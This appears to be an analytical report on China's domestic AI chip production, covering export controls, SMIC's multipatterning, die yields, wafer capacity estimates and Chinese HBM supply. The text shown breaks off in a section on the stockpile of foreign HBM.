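# China's Domestic AI Chip Production and Whether to Hinder It

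## The parts of an AI chip and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips. Each one contains several pieces of silicon: one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the logic dies with data. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them.

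The Chinese government wants its industry to be self-sufficient, able to make these chips and the machines used to make them without foreign suppliers. A 2014 national policy called for a world-leading semiconductor industry, in every part of the supply chain, by 2030. Since 2018 the United States has been tightening its export controls on chip technology. Export controls are rules that forbid selling an item to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses, or that require a licence to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the stated American aims are to limit China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them. The ways to limit production depend on how chips are made.

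### Design

Like any chip, Huawei's Ascend 950, the company's flagship AI chip in 2026, began as a list of requirements. Engineers turn the requirements into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate the model into a physical layout, and simulate the result many times before manufacturing begins. This process takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023). The main EDA suppliers include the American firms Cadence and Synopsys, which MacroPolo lists among the industry's chokepoints.

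Most chip designers own no factory. They send their design files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. They have to choose the foundry early, because each one issues its own design rules for each of its processes. A layout drawn for TSMC cannot be made at another foundry without changes.

The largest designers after Nvidia are Google, AMD and Amazon, all American. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a paper from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, ranks Huawei first among Chinese designers, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Design is one of China's stronger stages of chip production. Grunewald and Phenicie judged that Huawei's Ascend 910 of 2019 and Biren's BR100 of 2022 rivalled Nvidia's A100 in some respects, though the evidence for Biren was a test on a language model that was tiny even by the standards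 of the time. Foreign factories made both chips, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that virtually every Chinese developer of AI chips had used TSMC at some point.

### From wafer to logic die

The foundry starts with a wafer, a very pure and smooth disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, and a set of photomasks, which work like stencils for the circuit pattern. One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light on it through a photomask. The foundry then develops the chemical, much like a photograph, which opens gaps in it. An etching machine removes the film under the gaps, and the foundry washes off the remaining chemical and begins the next layer.

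Between these rounds, other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean off residue. Once the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) are complete, the factory builds layers of metal wiring above them in much the same way. The sequence takes hundreds of steps. Each step treats the entire wafer at once, so a factory can make trillions of transistors in one pass. At the end, a saw cuts the wafer into dies.

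A "process node" is a generation of this manufacturing, named in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, and so more computing on the same area. The number no longer measures anything on the chip, and Grunewald and Phenicie suggest reading it like the 4G and 5G of mobile networks.

A factory's lithography machines largely determine which nodes it can reach. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China cannot import, use light of a much shorter wavelength than older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print finer lines. A factory with only DUV machines can still get finer lines by printing one layer in several steps, a method called multipatterning. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, used it to make the 7 nm processor in a 2023 Huawei phone, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts.

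Yield is the share of dies that work. New processes tend to start with a low yield and improve as engineers track down the sources of defects, but starting yields vary widely. When 3 nm production began in 2022, Samsung reportedly got 10–20% and TSMC 60–80%. In February 2026, the Taipei Times (2026) put the yield on Cambricon's best processors at about 20%. The factory pays for the whole wafer regardless of how many dies work. Yield probably also shaped the design of the Ascend 950. Its two logic dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 in the previous chip. The research group Epoch AI interprets the change as an adaptation to SMIC's manufacturing, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

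TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication. CEIAS estimates that Chinese logic manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC. According to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, all of China's AI chip companies depend on SMIC's capacity, so Huawei and Cambricon compete for the same production lines as well as for customers.

### Memory, packaging and the server

A logic die sits idle while it waits for data. HBM reduces the wait by stacking dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM), joining them with vertical connections and placing the stack right beside the logic die. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. China's main contender is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). By October 2025, CXMT had reportedly delivered samples of HBM3 to Huawei, while the three leaders were preparing to mass-produce the newer HBM4,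 according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*.

It is unclear how much HBM China makes now. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. The shortage shows in Huawei's plans for two versions of the Ascend 950, built around the same logic dies. The 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data per second to and from memory, while the 950PR, which probably uses a cheaper and more available kind of memory, can move 1.6.

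Packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks. In a leading AI chip, they sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks this way. TSMC dominates this stage too, with its CoWoS technique. China has long been fairly strong in conventional packaging, where JCET and Tianshui Huatian are large firms, but much less so in advanced packaging. Some packages fail, which is expensive because a failure can ruin dies and memory that had already passed their tests.

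Memory and packaging limited the world's production of AI chips in 2025, although the logic die is the hardest part to make. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity that year but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies; phones and other products used much of the rest. China, by contrast, is short of advanced logic capacity as well as memory and packaging.

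The finished chip goes onto a circuit board, and typically four to eight boards go into a server together with an ordinary processor, networking and cooling. Data centres mount the servers in racks and wire them together. Nvidia links 72 chips in one rack so tightly that they behave almost like one machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 weaker chips across 16 racks. This partly makes up for each chip's weakness, but it uses more electricity, makes the system more complex and increases the number of chips Huawei needs.

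Chips differ so much in power that analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. An Ascend 950DT performs about half as many calculations per second as an H100, so two of them make roughly one H100-equivalent. The conversion uses the chips' specified speed and ignores memory, where the 950DT roughly matches the H100, as well as the links between chips and the software that runs on them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall short of their specifications in practice, mainly because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Even without that shortfall, it estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

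Chips sold under a Chinese brand can contain foreign-made parts. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea. Figures for "Chinese AI chips" can therefore include a good deal of foreign manufacturing, and a company can use up its stock of foreign parts without any visible change in its sales.

### The machines

Chipmaking equipment falls into a few classes. Most of the classes below appear in the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the machines that the United States restricted in December 2024.

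| Class of machine | What it does |
|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern with light |
| Deposition | Lays down thin films of material |
| Etch | Removes material where the pattern leaves gaps |
| Ion implantation and annealing | Adds atoms that change how silicon conducts, then heats the wafer to fix them in place |
| Polishing | Flattens the surface between layers |
| Cleaning | Takes off particles and chemical residue |
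| Metrology and inspection | Measures features and finds defects early |

Packaging needs further machines, for bonding dies together and testing them.

ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lead the chipmaking equipment business. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the world market at $136.2 billion that year and ASML's share at $27.5 billion. ASML is the only company that sells EUV lithography machines. Lam and Tokyo Electron are strong in deposition and etch, KLA is strong in measurement and inspection, and Applied Materials sells several classes of equipment. Chinese equipment makers such as Naura and AMEC have made real progress in deposition, etching and cleaning, but China lags most in lithography.

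A factory in Shanghai that wants to make advanced logic dies has to buy machines from suppliers in three countries, whose governments can block the sales. The same types of machine also make memory and less advanced chips for cars and household appliances. Some work equally well for old and new processes, which makes it hard to deny China tools for the new ones without disrupting trade in tools for the old ones.

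### Controls on chips, on parts and on machines

A government that wants to limit China's computing power can restrict three kinds of goods.

A government can restrict exports of finished AI chips. A Chinese company that buys a thousand Nvidia chips can use them as soon as it has a data centre ready, so blocking the sale directly denies the company that computing power.

Export controls can restrict the parts of a chip. The main example is HBM, which the United States controlled in December 2024, separately from equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Logic dies also count as parts when a foreign foundry makes them to a Chinese firm's design. Restricting parts takes longer to have an effect because buyers can stockpile them. In 2026, Huawei was still using up foreign HBM that Chinese firms had bought before the rule took effect.

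A government can also restrict chipmaking machines, along with the spare parts, servicing, software and specialised chemicals that factories need to use them. It can even restrict the components that go into the machines. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists keeping Western components from China's own equipment makers as one goal of the American controls of October 2022, beside cutting off high-end chips and cutting off design tools and machines. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, also covers equipment "and components therefor". Machine controls are the slowest to take effect, because equipment already inside a Chinese factory keeps running. A sales ban mostly limits how far the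 factory can expand and which node it can reach next, while withholding servicing and spare parts takes effect sooner.

Controls on chipmaking machines are also easier to enforce than controls on chips. Chips are small and made by the million, and smugglers have moved them inside ordinary servers. Chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install without the manufacturer's help. The Next Web gives the example of a lithography machine that costs $200 million and needs years of servicing by its maker. The advantage is greatest for machines that only the controlling countries can supply.

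The policy question is whether the United States and its allies should restrict the parts and the machines to slow China's own production of AI chips, and if so, how tightly. Governments can decide separately whether to sell China finished chips. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), an influential early proposal from Georgetown University, recommended tight limits on machines, materials and factory software but broad permission to sell China finished chips for peaceful commercial use. The reasoning was that if China had to import its advanced chips, it would stay dependent on its suppliers, who could then deny chips to its military or for mass surveillance while ordinary trade continued.

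American policy has not followed that plan, or any single plan. The 2022 controls restricted both chips and machines. In January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department stopped presuming refusal for certain advanced finished chips and began deciding case by case. Congress meanwhile took up the MATCH Act to tighten the limits on machines. For a few months, policy thus moved towards something like Khan's combination, though Washington had not agreed on it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders then agreed, in early December, to add to the annual defence bill a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class.

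The two decisions affect each other. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei, and its money helps pay for the next Chinese factory. Refusing to sell China finished chips while still selling it the machines to make them could therefore speed up Chinese production. If the machines are restricted too, Huawei may have more orders than SMIC can fill.

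## Making advanced processors with older lithography

The number of orders SMIC can fill depends on what it can print with DUV machines. The best of these use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The finest wires on SMIC's newest process repeat every 32.5 nm, about a sixth of that wavelength. SMIC can make them without EUV, but doing so takes more manufacturing steps and more time, and produces more faulty dies.

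### Why 193 nm light runs out

A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1, but immersion machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the light, the design of the photomask and the quality of the light-sensitive chemical. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but in a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25.

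That floor comes from how a lens forms an image. A photomask with regular lines splits the light into several beams, and finer lines spread the beams further apart. The lens has to catch at least two beams to reproduce the lines. At k1 = 0.25, two beams just fit through opposite edges of the lens. With any finer lines, only one beam gets through, and the wafer receives light with no pattern.

For immersion DUV, the limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which means a pitch of about 72 nm. Standard EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nm, or a pitch of about 20 nm.

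Factories stay somewhat above these limits. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis and measured its layers. The middle wiring layers, which foundries usually design at the limit of a single DUV exposure, had a pitch of about 80 nm (k1 = 0.28). Closer to the transistors, two wiring layers had pitches of 40 and 38 nm, and the lowest had a pitch of 32.5 nm. The fins, thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, were about 32 nm apart. A single DUV exposure cannot print pitches this small. An EUV machine could print even the 32.5 nm layer in one exposure, at a fairly comfortable k1 of 0.4.

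### Double and quadruple patterning

The most obvious way around the limit is to split the pattern between two photomasks. The foundry prints and etches every other line, then prints and etches the lines in between. The two exposures can be misaligned, however. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to the left, the gap to the left of each line it prints is 3 nm too narrow and the gap to the right is 3 nm too wide. For lines 16 nm wide, that error is almost a fifth of the line width.

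For the tightest layers, foundries therefore prefer self-aligned double patterning, in which the thickness of a film sets the spacing:

1. The foundry prints lines at twice the desired pitch and etches them into a temporary material. Engineers call these lines mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats the mandrels evenly, on their tops and sides.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
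4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where there was one line.
5. A further etch transfers the pattern of the spacers into the material below.
6. At least one more exposure cuts the lines to length, because the spacers run around the ends of the mandrels in closed loops and a circuit needs separate segments.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 5, using the first set of spacers as mandrels for the second. A printed pitch of 130 nm becomes 65 nm and then 32.5 nm.

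The resolution limit determines which patterning method SMIC needs for each layer. Double patterning can reach 40 nm because it starts from 80 nm, which DUV can print, and it can barely reach 38 nm, starting from 76 nm. Reaching 32.5 nm with double patterning would require starting from 65 nm, which is below the 72 nm limit, so SMIC needs quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner reached the same conclusion from the shapes of the lines.

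The table shows how much work one layer takes in a simple version of each method. Real processes vary, and the cuts often need several exposures.

| Method | Exposures | Spacer films | Etching steps for the lines | Finest pitch with immersion DUV, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 72 nm |
| Two interleaved exposures | 2 | 0 | 2 | 36 nm |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 1, plus cuts | 1 | 4 | 36 nm |
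| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 1, plus cuts | 2 | 7 | 18 nm |

Even with self-alignment, the cuts have to land on the right lines. Small errors in the width of a mandrel or the thickness of a film also repeat across the whole wafer. In the lowest wiring layer of the Huawei processor, line widths alternated between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm. Uneven wires have uneven resistance, so designers have to leave a larger margin for error.

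Each extra exposure also takes up time on a lithography machine, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. The added films and etches require more deposition and etching machines. According to *华为43%，寒武11%* ("Huawei 43%, Cambricon 11%"), a July 2026 column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, a wafer takes SMIC two to three times as long as it takes TSMC and costs 40–50% more. The column is pseudonymous and some of its figures contradict each other, so these numbers are rough at best.

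### From the Mate 60 Pro to N+3

Multipatterning was invented outside China, and TSMC was using it to mass-produce 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018. TSMC later adopted EUV for its speed and reliability. SMIC followed with a process called N+1. By July 2022, it was selling N+1 chips for mining cryptocurrency, which are easier to make than phone processors because they contain no dense on-chip memory.

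SMIC's next process, N+2, drew much more attention. On 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made using N+2. The United States had intended its October 2022 export controls to push Chinese foundries back to processes older than 14 nm. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that the sanctions had failed.

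CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023) gave a less dramatic explanation. SMIC had been making 14 nm chips since 2019, and industry sources told CSIS that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its 14 nm equipment for 7 nm. SMIC had also been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. It already owned most of the machines it needed, and in 2021 it mainly lacked practice. The phone was therefore good evidence that the controls had come too late to prevent 7 nm production, but much weaker evidence about whether they would limit later advances.

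SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950 on its next process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner, who took apart the Kirin 9030, put the density of N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV on some layers. Multipatterning accounts for only part of this density. SMIC also shrank the standard building blocks of the circuit by about a tenth in each direction, used only two fins per transistor and placed electrical contacts directly on top of the transistors' gates. Using fewer fins saves space, but each transistor then carries less current.

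SMIC has roughly caught up with TSMC's N6 process in density, but not in cost or maturity. N6 uses double patterning where SMIC needs quadruple patterning. The Kirin 9030 also uses a lot of power for its performance. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's best core at integer arithmetic, and draws 1 watt compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, and some from the newer TSMC processes that Apple uses.

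Nvidia's Rubin AI chips use TSMC's N3P process, which has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects both companies to improve through 2030, with SMIC staying at about half of TSMC's density.

SMIC's next planned process is N+4. Ahmad and Wagner outline how it could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process. One of the wiring layers with a 40 nm pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nm. Double patterning would then require a single DUV exposure to print a 70 nm pitch, which is just beyond its limit, so this layer and probably one more would also need quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect all of them together to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. CSIS noted in 2023 that no major chipmaker outside China had ever mass-produced 5 nm chips without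 EUV. Epoch AI expects N+4 to first appear in Huawei's AI chips in late 2028, with the Ascend 970.

N+5, which may follow N+4, would carry power through the back of the wafer and might reach 164 million. After that, shrinking with DUV becomes increasingly unattractive. Chinese-made EUV machines could change this, but Epoch AI does not expect them before 2030. Huawei is also starting to stack logic dies on top of each other, beginning with a phone processor (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, 2026).

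### Why large dies are so hard to make

Dust, misaligned cuts and broken lines all leave defects. Suppose that they fall on the wafer at random, with an average of D defects per square millimetre. A die with area A then catches A × D defects on average, and the chance that it catches none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield. Because the area sits in the exponent, yield falls steeply as dies get larger.

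Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, assuming a 70% yield. That implies D = 0.0026, or about one defect per 384 mm². The table applies the same defect density to larger dies and adds a more pessimistic case in which the phone processor's yield is 50%.

| Die area | Yield if the phone processor yields 70% | Yield if it yields 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone processor) | 70% | 50% |
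| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 13% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 3% |
| 800 mm² (near the largest printable die) | 12% | 2% |

By this arithmetic, Huawei gained a lot by shrinking its dies. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Ignoring the incomplete dies at the edge, it holds about 106 dies of 665 mm² or 177 dies of 400 mm². In the 70% case, 19 of the larger dies or 62 of the smaller ones would work. The Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950 each need two dies, so one wafer supplies 9 of the 910C or 31 of the 950. Each 950 contains 40% less logic silicon, but the wafer still yields twice as much working silicon in total. Huawei could use the larger die for the 910C partly because TSMC made many of those dies.

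TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise describes small dies joined by advanced packaging as the way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

The formula is a simplification. Real defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and others none, and large dies have somewhat higher yields than the formula predicts. AI chips also consist of many identical cores, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slightly weaker model. The 70% figure is an assumption, and nobody outside SMIC and its customers seems to have a reliable one.

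Differences in die size could explain some of the disagreement among published yield estimates, most of which do not give a die size. In 2023, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's 7 nm yield was about 50%, against 76% for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017. The TMTPost column puts SMIC's yield just above 50% in 2025. The 20% reported for Cambricon's best processors in early 2026 is compatible with these figures, because a foundry that gets 50% or more on phone processors could easily get 20% on large AI dies. These estimates mostly concern N+2. For N+3, an analyst at TechInsights expected "significant yield challenges" because of the very tight wiring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

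Low yield adds little to the cost of an AI chip compared with its selling price. CSIS estimated that Apple paid TSMC about $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer. If SMIC's wafers cost $15,000, the logic in an Ascend 950 would cost less than $500 in the 70% case and about $1,300 in the 50% case. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the chip sells for around $20,000. Huawei can afford those costs, especially with state support, but it cannot easily replace the lost output, because making bad dies uses up scarce machine time.

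### Wafers per month

SMIC's advanced capacity is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give a high estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also from SemiAnalysis, and call their own numbers conservative. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei gives a low estimate from unnamed sources, which Reuters reported in February in *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Shilov, in *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, quotes figures from the bank UBS, but they include 22 and 28 nm production, so the 7 nm part must be considerably smaller.

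| Source | What it counts | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2023 | SMIC, 7 nm only | about 12,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, via Reuters, February 2026 | All of China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | under 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS, via Shilov, 2026 | All of China, 22/28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 |
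| TMTPost, July 2026 | SMIC, N+2 | goal of 70,000 by the end of 2026 |

Part of the gap may arise because Patel and colleagues count what the installed machines could process, while Nikkei's sources describe what the factories produce, and a new line takes a long time to reach full speed. That probably does not explain a gap this large, and no public evidence settles which number is more accurate.

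The targets are even less certain. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites the same Nikkei report for an official goal of adding another 500,000 wafers by 2030. That increase would be 25 times the output Nikkei reported for early 2026, and it would depend on machines that China either cannot freely import or has not yet built.

SMIC's results for the second and third quarters of 2026 show that the company was busy but give little information about advanced chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and told customers that prices would rise. SMIC added capacity for 8,000 300 mm wafers a month that quarter, across all its processes, and TrendForce reported that management was reconsidering its expansion plans. In the third quarter, revenue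 reached a record $3.19 billion, 91% of it from China. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, presents this as a sign that the move to domestic chips is irreversible. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive singled out were power, memory and controller chips, which are used alongside the AI processor and which SMIC can generally make on older lines.

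New capacity also takes a long time to turn into chips. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At that pace, a production line that opened in the summer of 2026 will add nothing to that year's sales. The long cycle also slows learning. Engineers can check many things on unfinished wafers, but they can see how a change affects the finished chip only once or twice a year, instead of four times at TSMC's pace.

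### Huawei's own factories and the rest of the queue

SMIC may not remain the only important supplier. In August 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), the Financial Times reported that one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. At full capacity, the three could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs these plants, but Tom's Hardware describes the ownership as unclear. Patel and colleagues also estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. There is still no evidence that the plants are producing AI dies in volume.

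Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can now also make 7 nm chips. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, its output is expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Sanctioning only SMIC would then miss part of China's advanced production.

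For now, about fifteen chip designers compete for SMIC's 7 nm lines, according to Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026). The TMTPost column, the most detailed account of how the lines are shared, puts Huawei's share of N+2 capacity at 43% under a five-year contract, Cambricon's at 9–11% and that of Alibaba's T-Head at 5–8%. Startups such as Biren and Moore Threads split the rest. By this account, SMIC sets priority by factors other than price. Huawei comes first because of its national importance and because its engineers spent years beside SMIC's production lines helping to raise the yield. Cambricon benefits from its ties to Beijing's city government, whose investment companies own shares in SMIC's Beijing plants.

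These percentages may be unreliable, because the column equates Huawei's 43% with 15,000 wafers a month, which implies a total of 35,000 rather than the 70,000 it gives elsewhere. The ranking is more believable because it matches Huawei's and Cambricon's market positions.

AI chips also compete with phone processors for SMIC's capacity. CSIS assumed 550 phone processors per wafer, and Huawei reportedly expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024. At a 50% yield, that many phones would take about 18,000 wafers a month. Huawei's AI chips need far fewer wafers, since Epoch AI expects about 1.1 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take roughly 3,000 a month in the 70% case above and 7,600 in the 50% case. Patel and colleagues note that Huawei could make fewer phone processors to free up capacity, and that rivals such as Xiaomi and Oppo don't compete for it because TSMC still makes their processors.

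Whether logic dies limit Chinese AI chip production therefore depends largely on which capacity estimate is right. If all of China makes fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month, Huawei's phones and AI chips could use them all, leaving very little for other designers. If SMIC alone can make 45,000 or more, it can produce more AI dies than China can get memory for. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would have more dies than memory for them, and Epoch AI also considers memory the tighter limit in 2026. That is plausible for Huawei even if capacity is low, because it gets priority for wafers, but a startup with lower priority could be short of wafers even with memory on order.

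## Memory and packaging for Chinese AI chips

Huawei could get more logic dies by making fewer phones, but it has no similar way to get more HBM. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is only starting to use its wafers for HBM, and the foreign HBM that Chinese firms bought before the export controls is running out.

### How factories make HBM

An HBM stack usually contains eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the logic die. Making one takes several steps beyond ordinary DRAM production:

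1. An etching machine cuts thousands of narrow holes into a DRAM wafer, and deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry data and power between the layers.
2. The factory glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds down its back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick, roughly the width of a fine hair. This exposes the far ends of the vias.
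3. A saw cuts the wafer into dies.
4. A bonding machine stacks the dies on the base die. Tiny balls of solder, called microbumps, connect each layer to the next.
5. The factory tests the stack, and a packaging company mounts it beside the logic die.

One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer works with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ, so a small failure rate per layer becomes a larger one for the stack.

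| Chance that one layer works | Yield with 8 layers | Yield with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 96% | 72% | 61% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 84% | 25% | 12% |

Testing the dies before stacking them removes many of the bad ones, but thinning and bonding can still damage good dies.

Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two unnamed people who put CXMT's yield for HBM3E, its most advanced HBM, at 20–30% and SK Hynix's at around 70%. If these figures refer to finished eight-layer stacks, CXMT gets each layer right about 84% of the time and SK Hynix about 96%. CXMT could then raise its output quickly with modest improvements, since getting each layer right 90% of the time would increase the number of working stacks by about 70%.

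### What CXMT and XMC can supply

The main HBM generations in current use are, from oldest to newest, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. An HBM3E stack can move up to about 1.2 terabytes per second. CXMT had begun trial production of HBM3E by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027. In late October, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months.

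CXMT's HBM3E may not yet perform well enough to count as HBM3E. In tests, its performance was closer to that of SK Hynix's HBM3, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign HBM3E. Meanwhile, Samsung was already selling HBM4 and sending customers samples of its successor.

The constraint is HBM rather than ordinary DRAM. CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and in 2025 Patel and colleagues put its capacity at more than 250,000 wafers a month. They calculated that less than half of that capacity could supply tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. CXMT first has to install the equipment for vias and stacking, and then raise its yield. It would also lose sales of ordinary memory by moving wafers to HBM, in what Downing describes as a record year for Chinese memory makers.

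Epoch AI uses these SemiAnalysis estimates of how much capacity CXMT will move:

| End of year | CXMT wafers per month for HBM | Share of its DRAM capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

The figure for 2026 seems high given Downing's report that no Chinese company had HBM in volume in late November. They could both be true, because Epoch AI assumes a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so most wafers that CXMT starts in late 2026 will become AI chips in 2027. This delay and the assumption that CXMT reaches each year's figure only at the end of the year together reduce Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

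XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, is the other Chinese source of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, that it is HBM3 or better, and that all of it goes to Huawei. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers buy more. On these assumptions, the two suppliers provide enough HBM for about 240,000 Huawei AI chips in 2026. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had forecast 250,000–300,000, but for an older chip that needs twice as many HBM stacks.

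HBM supply could grow much faster later in the decade. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and if it also devotes 30% of that capacity to HBM, its HBM wafer output would be about ten times its level at the end of 2026. CXMT's underlying DRAM is also improving. The company announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September 2026, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). The first products were two memory chips for mobile devices, which don't need HBM's kind of stacking.

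### The foreign stockpile

Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the American controls took full effect at the end of December 2024. Patel and colleagues traced 11.4 million of them to Samsung, including 7 million shipped in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

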